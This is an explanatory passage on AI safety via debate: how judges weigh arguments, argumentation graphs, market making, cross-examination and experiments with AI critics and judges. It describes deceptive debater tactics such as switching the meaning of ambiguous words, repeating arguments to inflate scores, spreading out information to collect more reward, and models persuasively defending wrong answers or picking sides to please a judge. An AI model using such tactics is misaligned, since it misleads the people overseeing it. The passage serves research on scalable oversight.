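When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so each argument adds a fixed amount to the log odds for one side. Each debater should then show the strongest evidence available, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Bob has six reasons for Bali with a ratio of 2 each, and Alice has two reasons for Alaska that each count against Bali with a ratio of 1/3. If the judge hears all eight reasons, the odds are 64/9 and the judge is 88% confident in Bali. After two rounds, the judge has heard only two reasons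 from each side, so the odds are 4/9 and the judge is only 31% confident, because Bob had no time to give his other four reasons. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong reasons over one with many weak ones.

If both debaters start with their strongest points, the judge can sometimes stop early. A debater's next argument won't be stronger than the last, so the judge can work out the most the losing side could still gain. Short debates also work when the importance of each fact has a known limit. In one version, the first fact can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on. Even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of one fact, the error falls below a thousandth of the range of possible answers after 100 rounds.

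On other questions, the judge can end up far from the truth. This can happen when a claim is true only if many conditions hold, as with the fragile arguments in prover-estimator debate. Suppose a trip is possible only if ten independent conditions are met, and the judge gives each a 50% chance. All ten are met, but the debate lasts only five rounds. Bob confirms five conditions while Alice talks about irrelevant facts, and the judge ends with a credence of 1/32, or about 3%, that the trip is possible.

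Sometimes the judge learns nothing about the answer until the end. If the question is whether the sum of 1,024 random numbers is odd, a judge who has seen 1,023 of them still gives each answer a 50% chance. If odd numbers are rare, the judge may instead be very confident throughout and reverse the verdict every time an odd number appears.

A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Alice can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, such as a late passport that an expedited service would fix. Bob's reply returns the judge to their previous belief, but it uses a turn he needed for something else. Some problems take several turns to explain away.

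Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speaking. If this changes the rewards a lot, the debate probably isn't finding the truth. The test detects the judge who keeps changing sides, but a debate can pass it and still be unreliable. In the trip with ten conditions, for example, the judge ends up wrong whoever speaks first.

The model leaves out broad claims that commit a debater to something the opponent can attack, which Kovařík and Carey themselves thought were critical to debate. In the odd-total question, revealing numbers one at a time doesn't help the judge, but in the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice commits to every subtotal and the judge settles the question by reading 13 bits. Feature debate is a better guide to questions where debaters can only add more considerations.

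### Scoring a graph of arguments

Argumentation graphs are another way to combine reasons. Each argument is a point on the graph, with arrows showing which other arguments it supports or attacks. Each argument also has a base score from 0 to 1 for how strong it seems on its own. A formula then adjusts that score to account for the argument's supporters and attackers.

One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. If an argument's supporters have strengths $s_1,s_2,\dots$ and its attackers have strengths $t_1,t_2,\dots$, their combined forces are

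$$S=1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots,\qquad A=1-(1-t_1)(1-t_2)\cdots.$$

An argument with base score $\beta$ then has the strength

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\beta+(1-\beta)(S-A)&\text{if }S\ge A,\\ \beta-\beta(A-S)&\text{if }A>S.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the claim is that Bali is the better trip, with a neutral base score of 0.5. Bob argues that hotels there are cheap (base score 0.5). Alice argues against the claim that the passport won't arrive in time (0.8), and Bob replies that there is an expedited service (0.25). His reply lowers the strength of Alice's argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6. The main claim then has support $S$ = 0.5 and attack $A$ = 0.6, so its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the judge accepts claims at 0.5 or above, Bob loses.

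Now suppose Bob repeats his point about hotels in different words, and the graph includes both versions. $S$ rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the strength of the claim becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so Bob wins by repeating himself. DF-QuAD has no term for overlap between arguments, so somebody must notice the repetition and delete the copy. That takes the same judgement as giving the copied websites a ratio of 1.

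The strengths aren't probabilities either, so 0.575 doesn't mean that Bali has a 57.5% chance of being better. But people can trace the graph's verdict back to individual arguments. Anyone who disagrees can find the argument responsible, change its score and see how the verdict changes.

Researchers have started to combine these graphs with language models. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them, and DF-QuAD uses the scores to calculate the claim's strength. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models and accepts a claim if its strength is at least 0.5. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) applies DF-QuAD to models' summaries of political debates.

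*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also used the formula for training. Its system labels a claim true if the claim's strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain in between. When an untrained eight-billion-parameter model wrote and scored the arguments, the system labelled 58.5% of 750 claims correctly, compared with 63.5% when the same model gave labels directly. After the researchers trained a separate scorer on claims with known labels, the system reached 67.7%, slightly above the best direct method at 65.9%. On a set of real-world claims, the best direct method still did better.

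Some versions of the scorer also learned to give paraphrases of an argument similar scores. This makes the scores depend less on wording, but two paraphrases of the same argument still count twice. The scorer that was most accurate on the 750 claims was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments from good to bad. Scores can therefore produce accurate verdicts without being good measures of the individual arguments.

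Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested graphs on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, including online arguments, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions. A language model that read the transcripts directly was right 74.4% of the time, while the 2024 graph method reached at most 65.7%. Han and colleagues' version reached 78.4%. It builds arguments around the original speakers and takes the main claim's starting score from a separate AI model that specialises in choosing between given options.

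That other model scored 77.0% by itself, so the graph added only 1.4 points. When the model was already at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones. The formula helped somewhat, since a language model given the same graph and scores was right only 75.1% of the time when it made its own decision. But most of the questions were about who won, such as which side gained more support from the audience, so the results are better evidence that graphs can help predict what persuades people than that they help find the truth. On fact-checking, an existing method that builds graphs from web passages did worse than a model that just read the passages (62.3% compared with 78.0% on one dataset).

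### Rewarding changes in belief

Developers can train a judge to report honest credences by using questions whose answers they already know. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which the judge gets its best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. The Brier score is a common example. A judge that reports probability $p$ for a claim receives a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the claim is true and $p^2$ if it's false.

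Suppose a judge is 70% confident in Bali. With a squared penalty, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. If the penalty were instead the distance between the report and the truth, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so a judge trained that way would learn to exaggerate.

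Developers could also reward debaters for reducing the judge's squared-error penalty. If Bob's argument raises the judge's credence in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and Bob gains 0.21. If the claim is false, the penalty rises to 0.64 and he loses 0.39. A debater who thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true would therefore expect to lose 0.09 by making the argument. But this works only when the developers already know the answer.

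Rewarding debaters for changing the judge's mind in either direction requires no answer key. Katja Grace had proposed something similar under the name "How to buy a truth from a liar", but Christiano concluded that it wouldn't work, because the liar could collect more reward by giving out information in tiny pieces. A debater who moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again has caused 0.9 of movement, three times as much as by giving all the information at once.

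*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) develops a related idea using two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end. The adversary then gives the judge whatever argument will move their belief furthest from the forecast. The predictor updates its forecast, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

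For example, the predictor might forecast that the judge will end up 60% confident in Bali. The adversary mentions the passport, and the judge drops to 20%. The predictor lowers its forecast to match, so the adversary mentions the expedited service, and the judge rises to 70%. If no further argument would change the judge's mind, a well-trained predictor should learn to forecast 70% at the start. Hubinger compares the forecast to a price in a prediction market, and the adversary to a trader who profits whenever the price is wrong.

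The adversary doesn't have a side, so it has a reason to correct its own misleading arguments. If it has raised the judge's belief to 87% with three copied websites, and the predictor now expects 87%, it can gain by revealing the press release and bringing the judge's belief down to 43%. For this to work, the adversary must be myopic, meaning it optimizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could spread out its information, like Grace's liar. Hubinger thought this kind of myopia might be easier to check for than the kind that ordinary debate requires. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) also proposes market making as an alternative to debate, for groups of language models.

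The main objection is that a belief can stop changing without being true. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the adversary looks for persuasive arguments, which may not be relevant, and that one of its messages might convince the judge to ignore everything afterwards. The forecast would then be stable but could be wrong. Hubinger accepted that false arguments might convince people more than true ones even after they had heard every reply. He thought market making would probably do better than debate here because it isn't limited to the best case for two positions, but he didn't feel strongly about this.

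Market making may also cover fewer questions than debate. One commenter noted that if a question asks for the sum of a long list, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's subtotals and would have to see the whole calculation. In terms of the 2018 theorem, this would limit market making to NP, whereas debate reaches PSPACE. Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's forecasts for the two halves of the list, so the judge would only have to add two numbers. If the predictor is right about short lists, it can learn to be right about longer ones.

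The commenter objected that this requires the judge to trust forecasts that may still be wrong during training. Two wrong forecasts could even support each other, as when 8 − 5 = 2 is justified by 2 + 5 = 8 and vice versa. With sums, the judge can prevent this by insisting that every step refers to a shorter list, but it's much harder to say what the shorter version of a question about Alaska and Bali would be.

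Training might not converge. The same commenter imagined a judge who estimates how many of a huge number of coins landed heads and can look at only one coin at a time. The judge counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the predictor always gave the true total, the adversary would gain nothing by revealing all the coins, so it would do better to reveal them unpredictably. Hubinger answered that an adversary that considers how its habits affect the predictor isn't myopic in the sense he meant. He had ideas for training a myopic adversary, but said it was still pretty unknown whether they would work.

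## When should the judge believe what a debater says?

In a debate, most of the evidence comes from people or systems that are trying to win. When Bob says that the expedited passport service takes two weeks, his claim is evidence only if he would be less likely to make it if it were false. If he would be equally likely to make it either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim gives the judge no evidence. If he would make it 90% of the time when it's true and 60% of the time when it's false, the ratio is 1.5, which raises the judge's credence from 50% to 60%.

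### Grounds for believing a claim

The judge can do better by checking the claim. Suppose the judge looks at the passport office's website and has a 5% chance of misreading it. If the website seems to confirm Bob's claim, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the judge's credence rises from 50% to 95%. That credence depends on the judge's care and the website's accuracy rather than on Bob's honesty.

The judge can also consider whether Alice had a reason to refute the claim and didn't. Suppose she would dispute it 80% of the time if it were false, and 30% of the time if it were true, because a groundless objection sometimes works. Her silence is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises a credence of 50% to 78%. Her silence is much weaker evidence if she knows nothing about passports.

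Finally, Bob may have earned some trust by being right before. His record is useful only if he had as much to gain from lying then as he does now, and if he couldn't tell which claims the judge would check. Suppose the judge has looked up 100 of his claims about opening hours and found 98 true. That is weak evidence for his claims about engineering if he knows the judge can't assess them. The judge would learn more by picking some of his claims at random and having an expert investigate them, even if that took weeks.

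A track record can't help the judge choose between two copies of the same model, since they share it. It may still show how much to trust each role. The objections of a critic that objects to nearly every answer, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, deserve little trust, although its rare agreement might be strong evidence that an answer is correct.

### What one falsehood shows

If the judge catches Bob in a false claim about the passport service, that claim no longer supports his case, and the judge should believe his unchecked claims less. Whether Bali is also less likely to be the better trip depends on how much more often debaters get caught in false claims when defending a wrong answer than when defending a right one.

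If judges catch a falsehood in 60% of arguments for wrong answers and 20% of arguments for right ones, they are three times as likely to catch one in Bob's argument if his answer is wrong. A judge who thought his answer was 50% likely to be right would lower that to 25% after catching one. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the judge would lower it to 45%.

Mathematics may be closer to the second case. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe pilot debates in which models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. They wondered whether the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical reasoning. A critic could expose a bad step in these solutions without giving the judge much reason to think the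 final answer was wrong.

A deliberate lie is stronger evidence that a debater is defending the wrong answer when there is a short, convincing case for the right one, because a debater on the right side would then have little reason to invent facts. If the honest case is long and obscure, debaters on both sides may be tempted to lie. An honest mistake, such as misreading a timetable, suggests carelessness, which can weaken the case for a right answer as easily as the case for a wrong one.

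OpenAI's 2019 rules told the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies, so a single lie was enough to decide against a debater. Barnes and colleagues worried that during training, a judge might reliably prefer perfect honesty to lying, but not prefer a debater who lies a little to one who lies a lot. Models that start out dishonest would then have no gradual path to honesty.

One commenter on their writeup thought the rule might provide that path anyway, because the more blatant liar would usually be caught first. Suppose the judge can recognise a false statement in 30% of Alice's turns and 10% of Bob's. If they speak simultaneously and the debate ends when the judge catches only one of them, Alice loses about 79% of the time. The commenter added that much depends on how far judges reward debaters for being right about irrelevant points, because a debater who is caught will argue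 that the point doesn't matter.

### Cross-examination

Debaters can avoid telling a plain lie by using words with two meanings. In one of OpenAI's physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, it displaces the same amount as before. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of her argument that her opponent was attacking.

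The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters also have to be brief and will sometimes be unclear. Bob can explain that Alice has switched meanings, but the explanation takes up much of his 250-character allowance and is hard for a judge to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

Their solution was to let Bob question a copy of Alice as she was just after she wrote the claim. He has 200 characters for his question, and the copy has 200 for its answer. He can do this about ten times, using a fresh copy each time, and then quote whichever answer he likes to the judge. The copies can't communicate with each other and don't know what happened later in the debate. The judge reads only what Bob quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

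Suppose Bob asks copies of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they usually say no, he attacks the step from more displacement to spilled water. If they usually say yes, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If they avoid the question, he can rephrase it and show the judge that Alice won't say what she means. He can also show the judge if she later relies on a claim that her copies refused to endorse.

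Because Bob can question copies of Alice, she has to commit to a meaning before she knows which part of her argument he will attack. If her copies chose between the two meanings at random, ten questions would produce a contradiction 99.8% of the time. If they chose one meaning 90% of the time, ten questions would produce a contradiction only 65% of the time, but Bob would then know which meaning to attack.

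In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is thought to be a larger class of problems than PSPACE, and it includes some whose solutions may be too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of a program that runs for a million steps and uses a million bits of memory. In an ordinary recursive debate, she would say what the memory contained halfway through, and Bob would dispute the half with the error. But she can't fit a million bits into her message, so she describes the memory vaguely, then fills in details that make the half Bob disputes look right.

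With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice about individual bits at any step. The copies either contradict each other or answer as if they shared a complete record of the memory. If they are consistent, the record must contain an error, which Bob can trace to a single step. Only a few bits matter in that step, so the judge can check it. The argument assumes that Bob can predict the copies' answers, because he is a copy of Alice too, and that both debaters have enough computing power to find the error. Cross-examination therefore doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

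Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no figures. Their human debaters couldn't be copied, so the team proposed replaying the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the other side. This requires debaters to act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. The team also suggested using pairs of debaters, with one partner kept out of the room and questioned later, but hadn't tried it. A commenter warned that, under a version of that rule, a debater could ask a question so obscure that two honest partners would disagree.

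Training AI systems under this rule might also be unstable. A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with each other without Bob being able to predict what they will say, but Bob is a copy as well. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and partners must make the same move without a private signal. Opponents can predict and beat any move that partners can reliably agree on. Barnes and colleagues thought the cross-examination game had no equilibrium.

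### When judges check a critic's claims

In their May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues tested whether AI judges can use another system's criticism. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and argued for it. Before the speeches began, a copy of that model, acting as the critic, decided whether the answer was correct. It then argued for its view. A weaker model read the problem, the answer and two rounds of speeches, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

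The coding problems were 976 tasks from programming competitions. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver works out the rule behind some example grids and applies it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge therefore can't do well by always giving the same verdict. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 41%.

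| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
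| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences in macro-F1 could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Opus 4.5, a partial exception, had been too reluctant to accept right answers, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

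The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. The main prompt for the larger Qwen pairing included an instruction to be sceptical. In consultancy, this made the judge reject many more right answers without catching more wrong ones, which lowered the baseline for measuring the critic's gain. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The researchers didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might also shrink.

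One case shows how a good criticism helps. The task was to build a tree, a branching network that starts from a single node. Each node's count is the number of nodes in the group made up of itself and everything below it, and the counts must add up to a given number $s$. The proposer's program rejected $s$ only if it was smaller than the number of nodes, $n$. But the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, reached by attaching every other node directly to the first. With three nodes, the counts are then 3, 1 and 1, so a total of 3 is impossible, yet the program did not reject it.

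Without a critic, the judge checked the supplied examples and a trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program failed, the judge worked out the minimum itself, traced an input such as $n=3$, $s=3$, and rejected the program without having to trust the critic.

In a case from the gpt-oss pairing, a critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks and confidently dismissed the objection, but the row for zero relied on a special case that wasn't in the program. A judge's explanation can therefore look like checking even when the judge hasn't actually checked the code.

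Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. They also found that models were better at checking answers than producing them in all five pairings, including the two where the critic didn't help, so this simpler explanation alone can't account for when a critic helps.

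The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of the two conditions. Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's verdicts would have matched its score exactly, so the scores alone don't show whether the judge checked the critic's arguments or trusted them. The evidence for checking comes from a review of transcripts, which for the coding tasks covered only about 20 of each kind of verdict in each comparison.

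A second round of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening speech reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the coding tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the critic wasn't helping just by adding more text. These results are about single verdicts, and longer exchanges might still be useful in training.

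Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing a critic before relying on it. Developers would compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, then read some debates to see whether the judge really checks the critic's claims. This seems sensible for code, but on questions whose answers nobody can verify, developers would have to assume that results from easier questions carry over.

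### Speaking second and arguing for what you believe

Judges can also respond to features of a debate that have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers started with 300 questions, asked each model for its view several times in different words, and dropped the questions on which any model's view changed with the wording.

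When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models, with 290 debates per pairing. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest point and gets the last word.

Speaking order may not explain the whole effect. The first speaker also chose which side to defend, after reading a description of a fictional judge designed to clash with the model's own view. Models often chose the side this judge would favour. But the real judge was told to be objective and wasn't playing the character, so the second speaker may often have been left with the easier side. The researchers reran the debates in reverse order, but this wouldn't remove the problem if both models chose the same side when they went first.

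The models' choices also show that the side a debater chooses is poor evidence of what it believes if it knows who is judging. When Carro and colleagues left out the description of the judge, the models rarely chose to argue against their earlier views.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed, even though a different AI judge rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues think the difference in persuasiveness supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a judge could treat persuasiveness as a weak sign of sincerity.

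Another explanation is that the judge often agreed with the debaters before the debate began. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. An even split would be 50%. If the models and the judge share most of their moral views, a model arguing for its own view is also arguing for the judge's. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a lot, but didn't measure them. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether sincere debaters were more often correct.

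### Accepting only what passes a check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol for judging a claim without relying on the speaker's credibility. A person reviews one claim by a language model, asking for details and checking them. They accept the claim only after enough checks have passed, and reject it if any check fails or time runs out.

Suppose the model has written a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule has a conflict, the check has at least a $1/J$ chance of finding it. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, nothing the model says can make those times compatible.

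Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the organiser accepts only when the evidence reaches 20. For example, if every false claim fails a check half the time and the person makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes are enough.

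The 5% limit holds however cleverly the model argues. The evidence starts at 1. When a claim is false, each check either multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$, with probability at most $\bar q$, or reduces it to zero, so it can't grow on average. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, its average would be above 1.

A true claim has to pass every check, so a longer review gives it more chances to fail because of a bad answer or a reviewer's mistake. If it has at least a 98% chance of passing each check, it has at least a 90% chance of passing five, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 36% for 50 checks.

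The protocol works best when a small check is likely to expose any error. For example, Freivalds' check uses random numbers to test the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) with much less arithmetic than multiplying them again. A wrong product fails each check at least half the time. With assumed figures for human reliability, five checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% if the person does the full multiplication by hand. The full multiplication would also meet the 5% target if it were half as demanding as assumed.

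The schedule is much harder because there may be only one conflict among many requirements. With 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time, $\bar q$ is 0.991, and the evidence reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Checking every requirement twice would take 200 checks and miss a single conflict about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Random checks are a poor way to find a single error, though they would work well if a bad schedule broke many requirements.

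Nobody has tested the protocol with people. In the paper's simulations, one AI model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the evidence threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet hadn't changed were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases. That rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told to keep its defence convincing against a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance.

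On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers but only 25.0% of its right ones. On hard questions, the judge may not know what to ask. Asking questions until an answer seems convincing therefore can't replace a check with a known chance of finding an error.

### What the judge loses by ignoring trust

A judge who counts only passed checks ignores useful evidence. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in an answer, and a critic who is right 90% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike, says it's wrong but can't explain why. If the judge can rely on that record, their confidence should fall to about 21%. Under the interactive-proof protocol, the judge would disregard the critic's opinion and stay at 70%.

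This matters most when expertise is hard to put into words. An experienced physicist may see that a solution is wrong but be unable to give the judge a way to check, even though her opinion may be worth more than anything the judge could verify. The protocol also excludes questions about preferences, creative work and contested judgements, because its guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. A claim rejected under the protocol may still be true, since the reviewer may only have run out of time.

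Checking doesn't remove the need for trust altogether. The organiser who compares two sessions with the official records is trusting whoever wrote them, and a judge who looks up the passport service is trusting the website. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges that checking a source doesn't show that the source is correct.

A judge has more reason to ignore a debater's reputation when the verdict is also a training reward. If the judge believes a critic because it has been right 90% of the time, the critic can win without supporting its claims, and training no longer gives it a reason to stay accurate. The judge would have to keep checking a random sample of the critic's claims to know whether it was still right 90% of the time.

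A judge who doesn't trust an adviser can still use the advice to choose what to check. In an extension of the protocol, the organiser follows up anything suspicious in some rounds and checks a randomly chosen requirement in others. If half the rounds are random, each pass counts for about half as much, so the review needs roughly twice as many passes. But if a tip leads to a real conflict, the organiser can reject the schedule immediately, even if the tip came from a known liar. The critic's warning about the tree program worked the same way. If a critic instead says that a program has no bugs, the judge must either trust the critic or check the whole program.

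## Can the quality of an argument be scored apart from its power to persuade?

A judge who wants to reward good arguments needs a way to score quality that doesn't depend only on which argument persuaded them. Otherwise they will reward persuasiveness, and an argument can persuade people without giving them a good reason to accept its conclusion.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Researchers who use computers to assess arguments often start from a taxonomy that Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) set out in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. It has three main kinds of quality:

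- Logical quality, or cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are worth believing, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough support to make the conclusion rational.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness. An argument is reasonable if it helps resolve the disagreement in a way the audience can accept, which includes dealing with counterarguments.

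The taxonomy divides each kind further. Effectiveness, for example, covers clarity, suitable language, emotional appeal, the order of the points and the author's credibility. Credibility is therefore classed as a means of persuasion, whereas a judge deciding whether to believe Bob about the passport service would treat it as evidence.

Wachsmuth and colleagues published 320 arguments scored on 15 dimensions of quality, one of which is overall quality. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three of the researchers gave the scores themselves, on a scale from 1 to 3. The overall score reflected each scorer's own weighting of the other 14 dimensions, and it correlated most strongly with cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness.

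Of cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, only cogency is defined without reference to the audience. Effectiveness means persuading the audience, and reasonableness depends partly on what the audience will accept. A judge who gives a single score for overall quality is therefore partly scoring persuasiveness. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 83 papers, notes that some researchers reject the view that argument quality is only about persuasion.

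### Two replies about Bali

Suppose the traveller wants a place that reaches at least 25°C, and Alice has just warned that their passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob could reply, "Bali reaches about 30°C in June and Anchorage about 18°C, so only Bali is warm enough for you." Or he could say, "My sister was worried about her passport too. It came in nine days, and a week later she watched the sun rise from a volcano. Don't let a form keep you from that."

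A judge might score them like this:

| | Temperatures | Sister's passport |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 3 | 1 |
| Rhetorical | 2 | 3 |
| Dialectical | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The temperatures fully support the conclusion that only Bali is warm enough. The story of one passport that came quickly is weak evidence about the next one, but it is more moving. It also addresses Alice's objection, which the temperatures have no bearing on.

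Because the totals are equal, the winner depends on the weights. If logic counts double, the reply about temperatures wins 9 to 7. If either of the other scores counts double, the reply about the sister's passport wins by one point. A judge who cares about truth might want to count logic alone, but would then prefer the reply about temperatures, which doesn't answer the objection. Bob would do better to cite the passport office's figures on how many expedited passports arrive within two weeks, which could score highly on both logic and dialectic.

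Both replies defend Bali, so the judge can't use the scores to determine whether Bali is the right answer. A judge who reads only the text also can't know whether Bob has a sister.

### Rubrics, comparisons and ratings

The table is a simple rubric, in which a judge scores each argument against written criteria. Another method is pairwise comparison, where the judge reads two arguments and picks the better one on some criterion. The judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a 2 or a 3, but the comparison shows only which argument is better, not whether either is good.

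Researchers can turn many comparisons into a rating. The simplest is a win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side. Elo ratings, which come from chess, also allow for the strength of the opponents. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should beat the second with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used this formula to compare their four debating models. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, GPT-o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The formula predicted that GPT-o3 would win 76% of debates between them, and it won 80%.

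These ratings measure persuasiveness because they come from the judge's choice of winner. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula on a different scale, but its ratings come from AI models comparing the logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality of arguments on the same topic. The same formula can therefore measure persuasiveness or cogency, depending on what researchers ask the judge.

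Asking judges to score logic instead of persuasiveness may not change their scores much, though. A judge who finds the story about Bob's sister moving may also call it well supported. A score for logic still depends on the judge's impression of the argument, so it is separate from persuasiveness only if the judge can assess the two separately.

### Higher ratings for views a model rejects

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs, but a second AI judge rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. For each of the 145 questions, the researchers randomly picked three arguments a model had made for its own view and three it had made against it. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, compared these arguments in pairs without being told which model had written them or what that model's stated beliefs were.

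The judge answered a separate question for each of four criteria: which argument added more to an understanding of the topic (global relevance), which was clearer, which had better evidence, and which attacked the opponent less. On the first three, it preferred arguments against the writer's own view, by margins far too large to be due to chance. Those arguments were also slightly more combative, since the judge picked them as the less attacking ones only 46% of the time.

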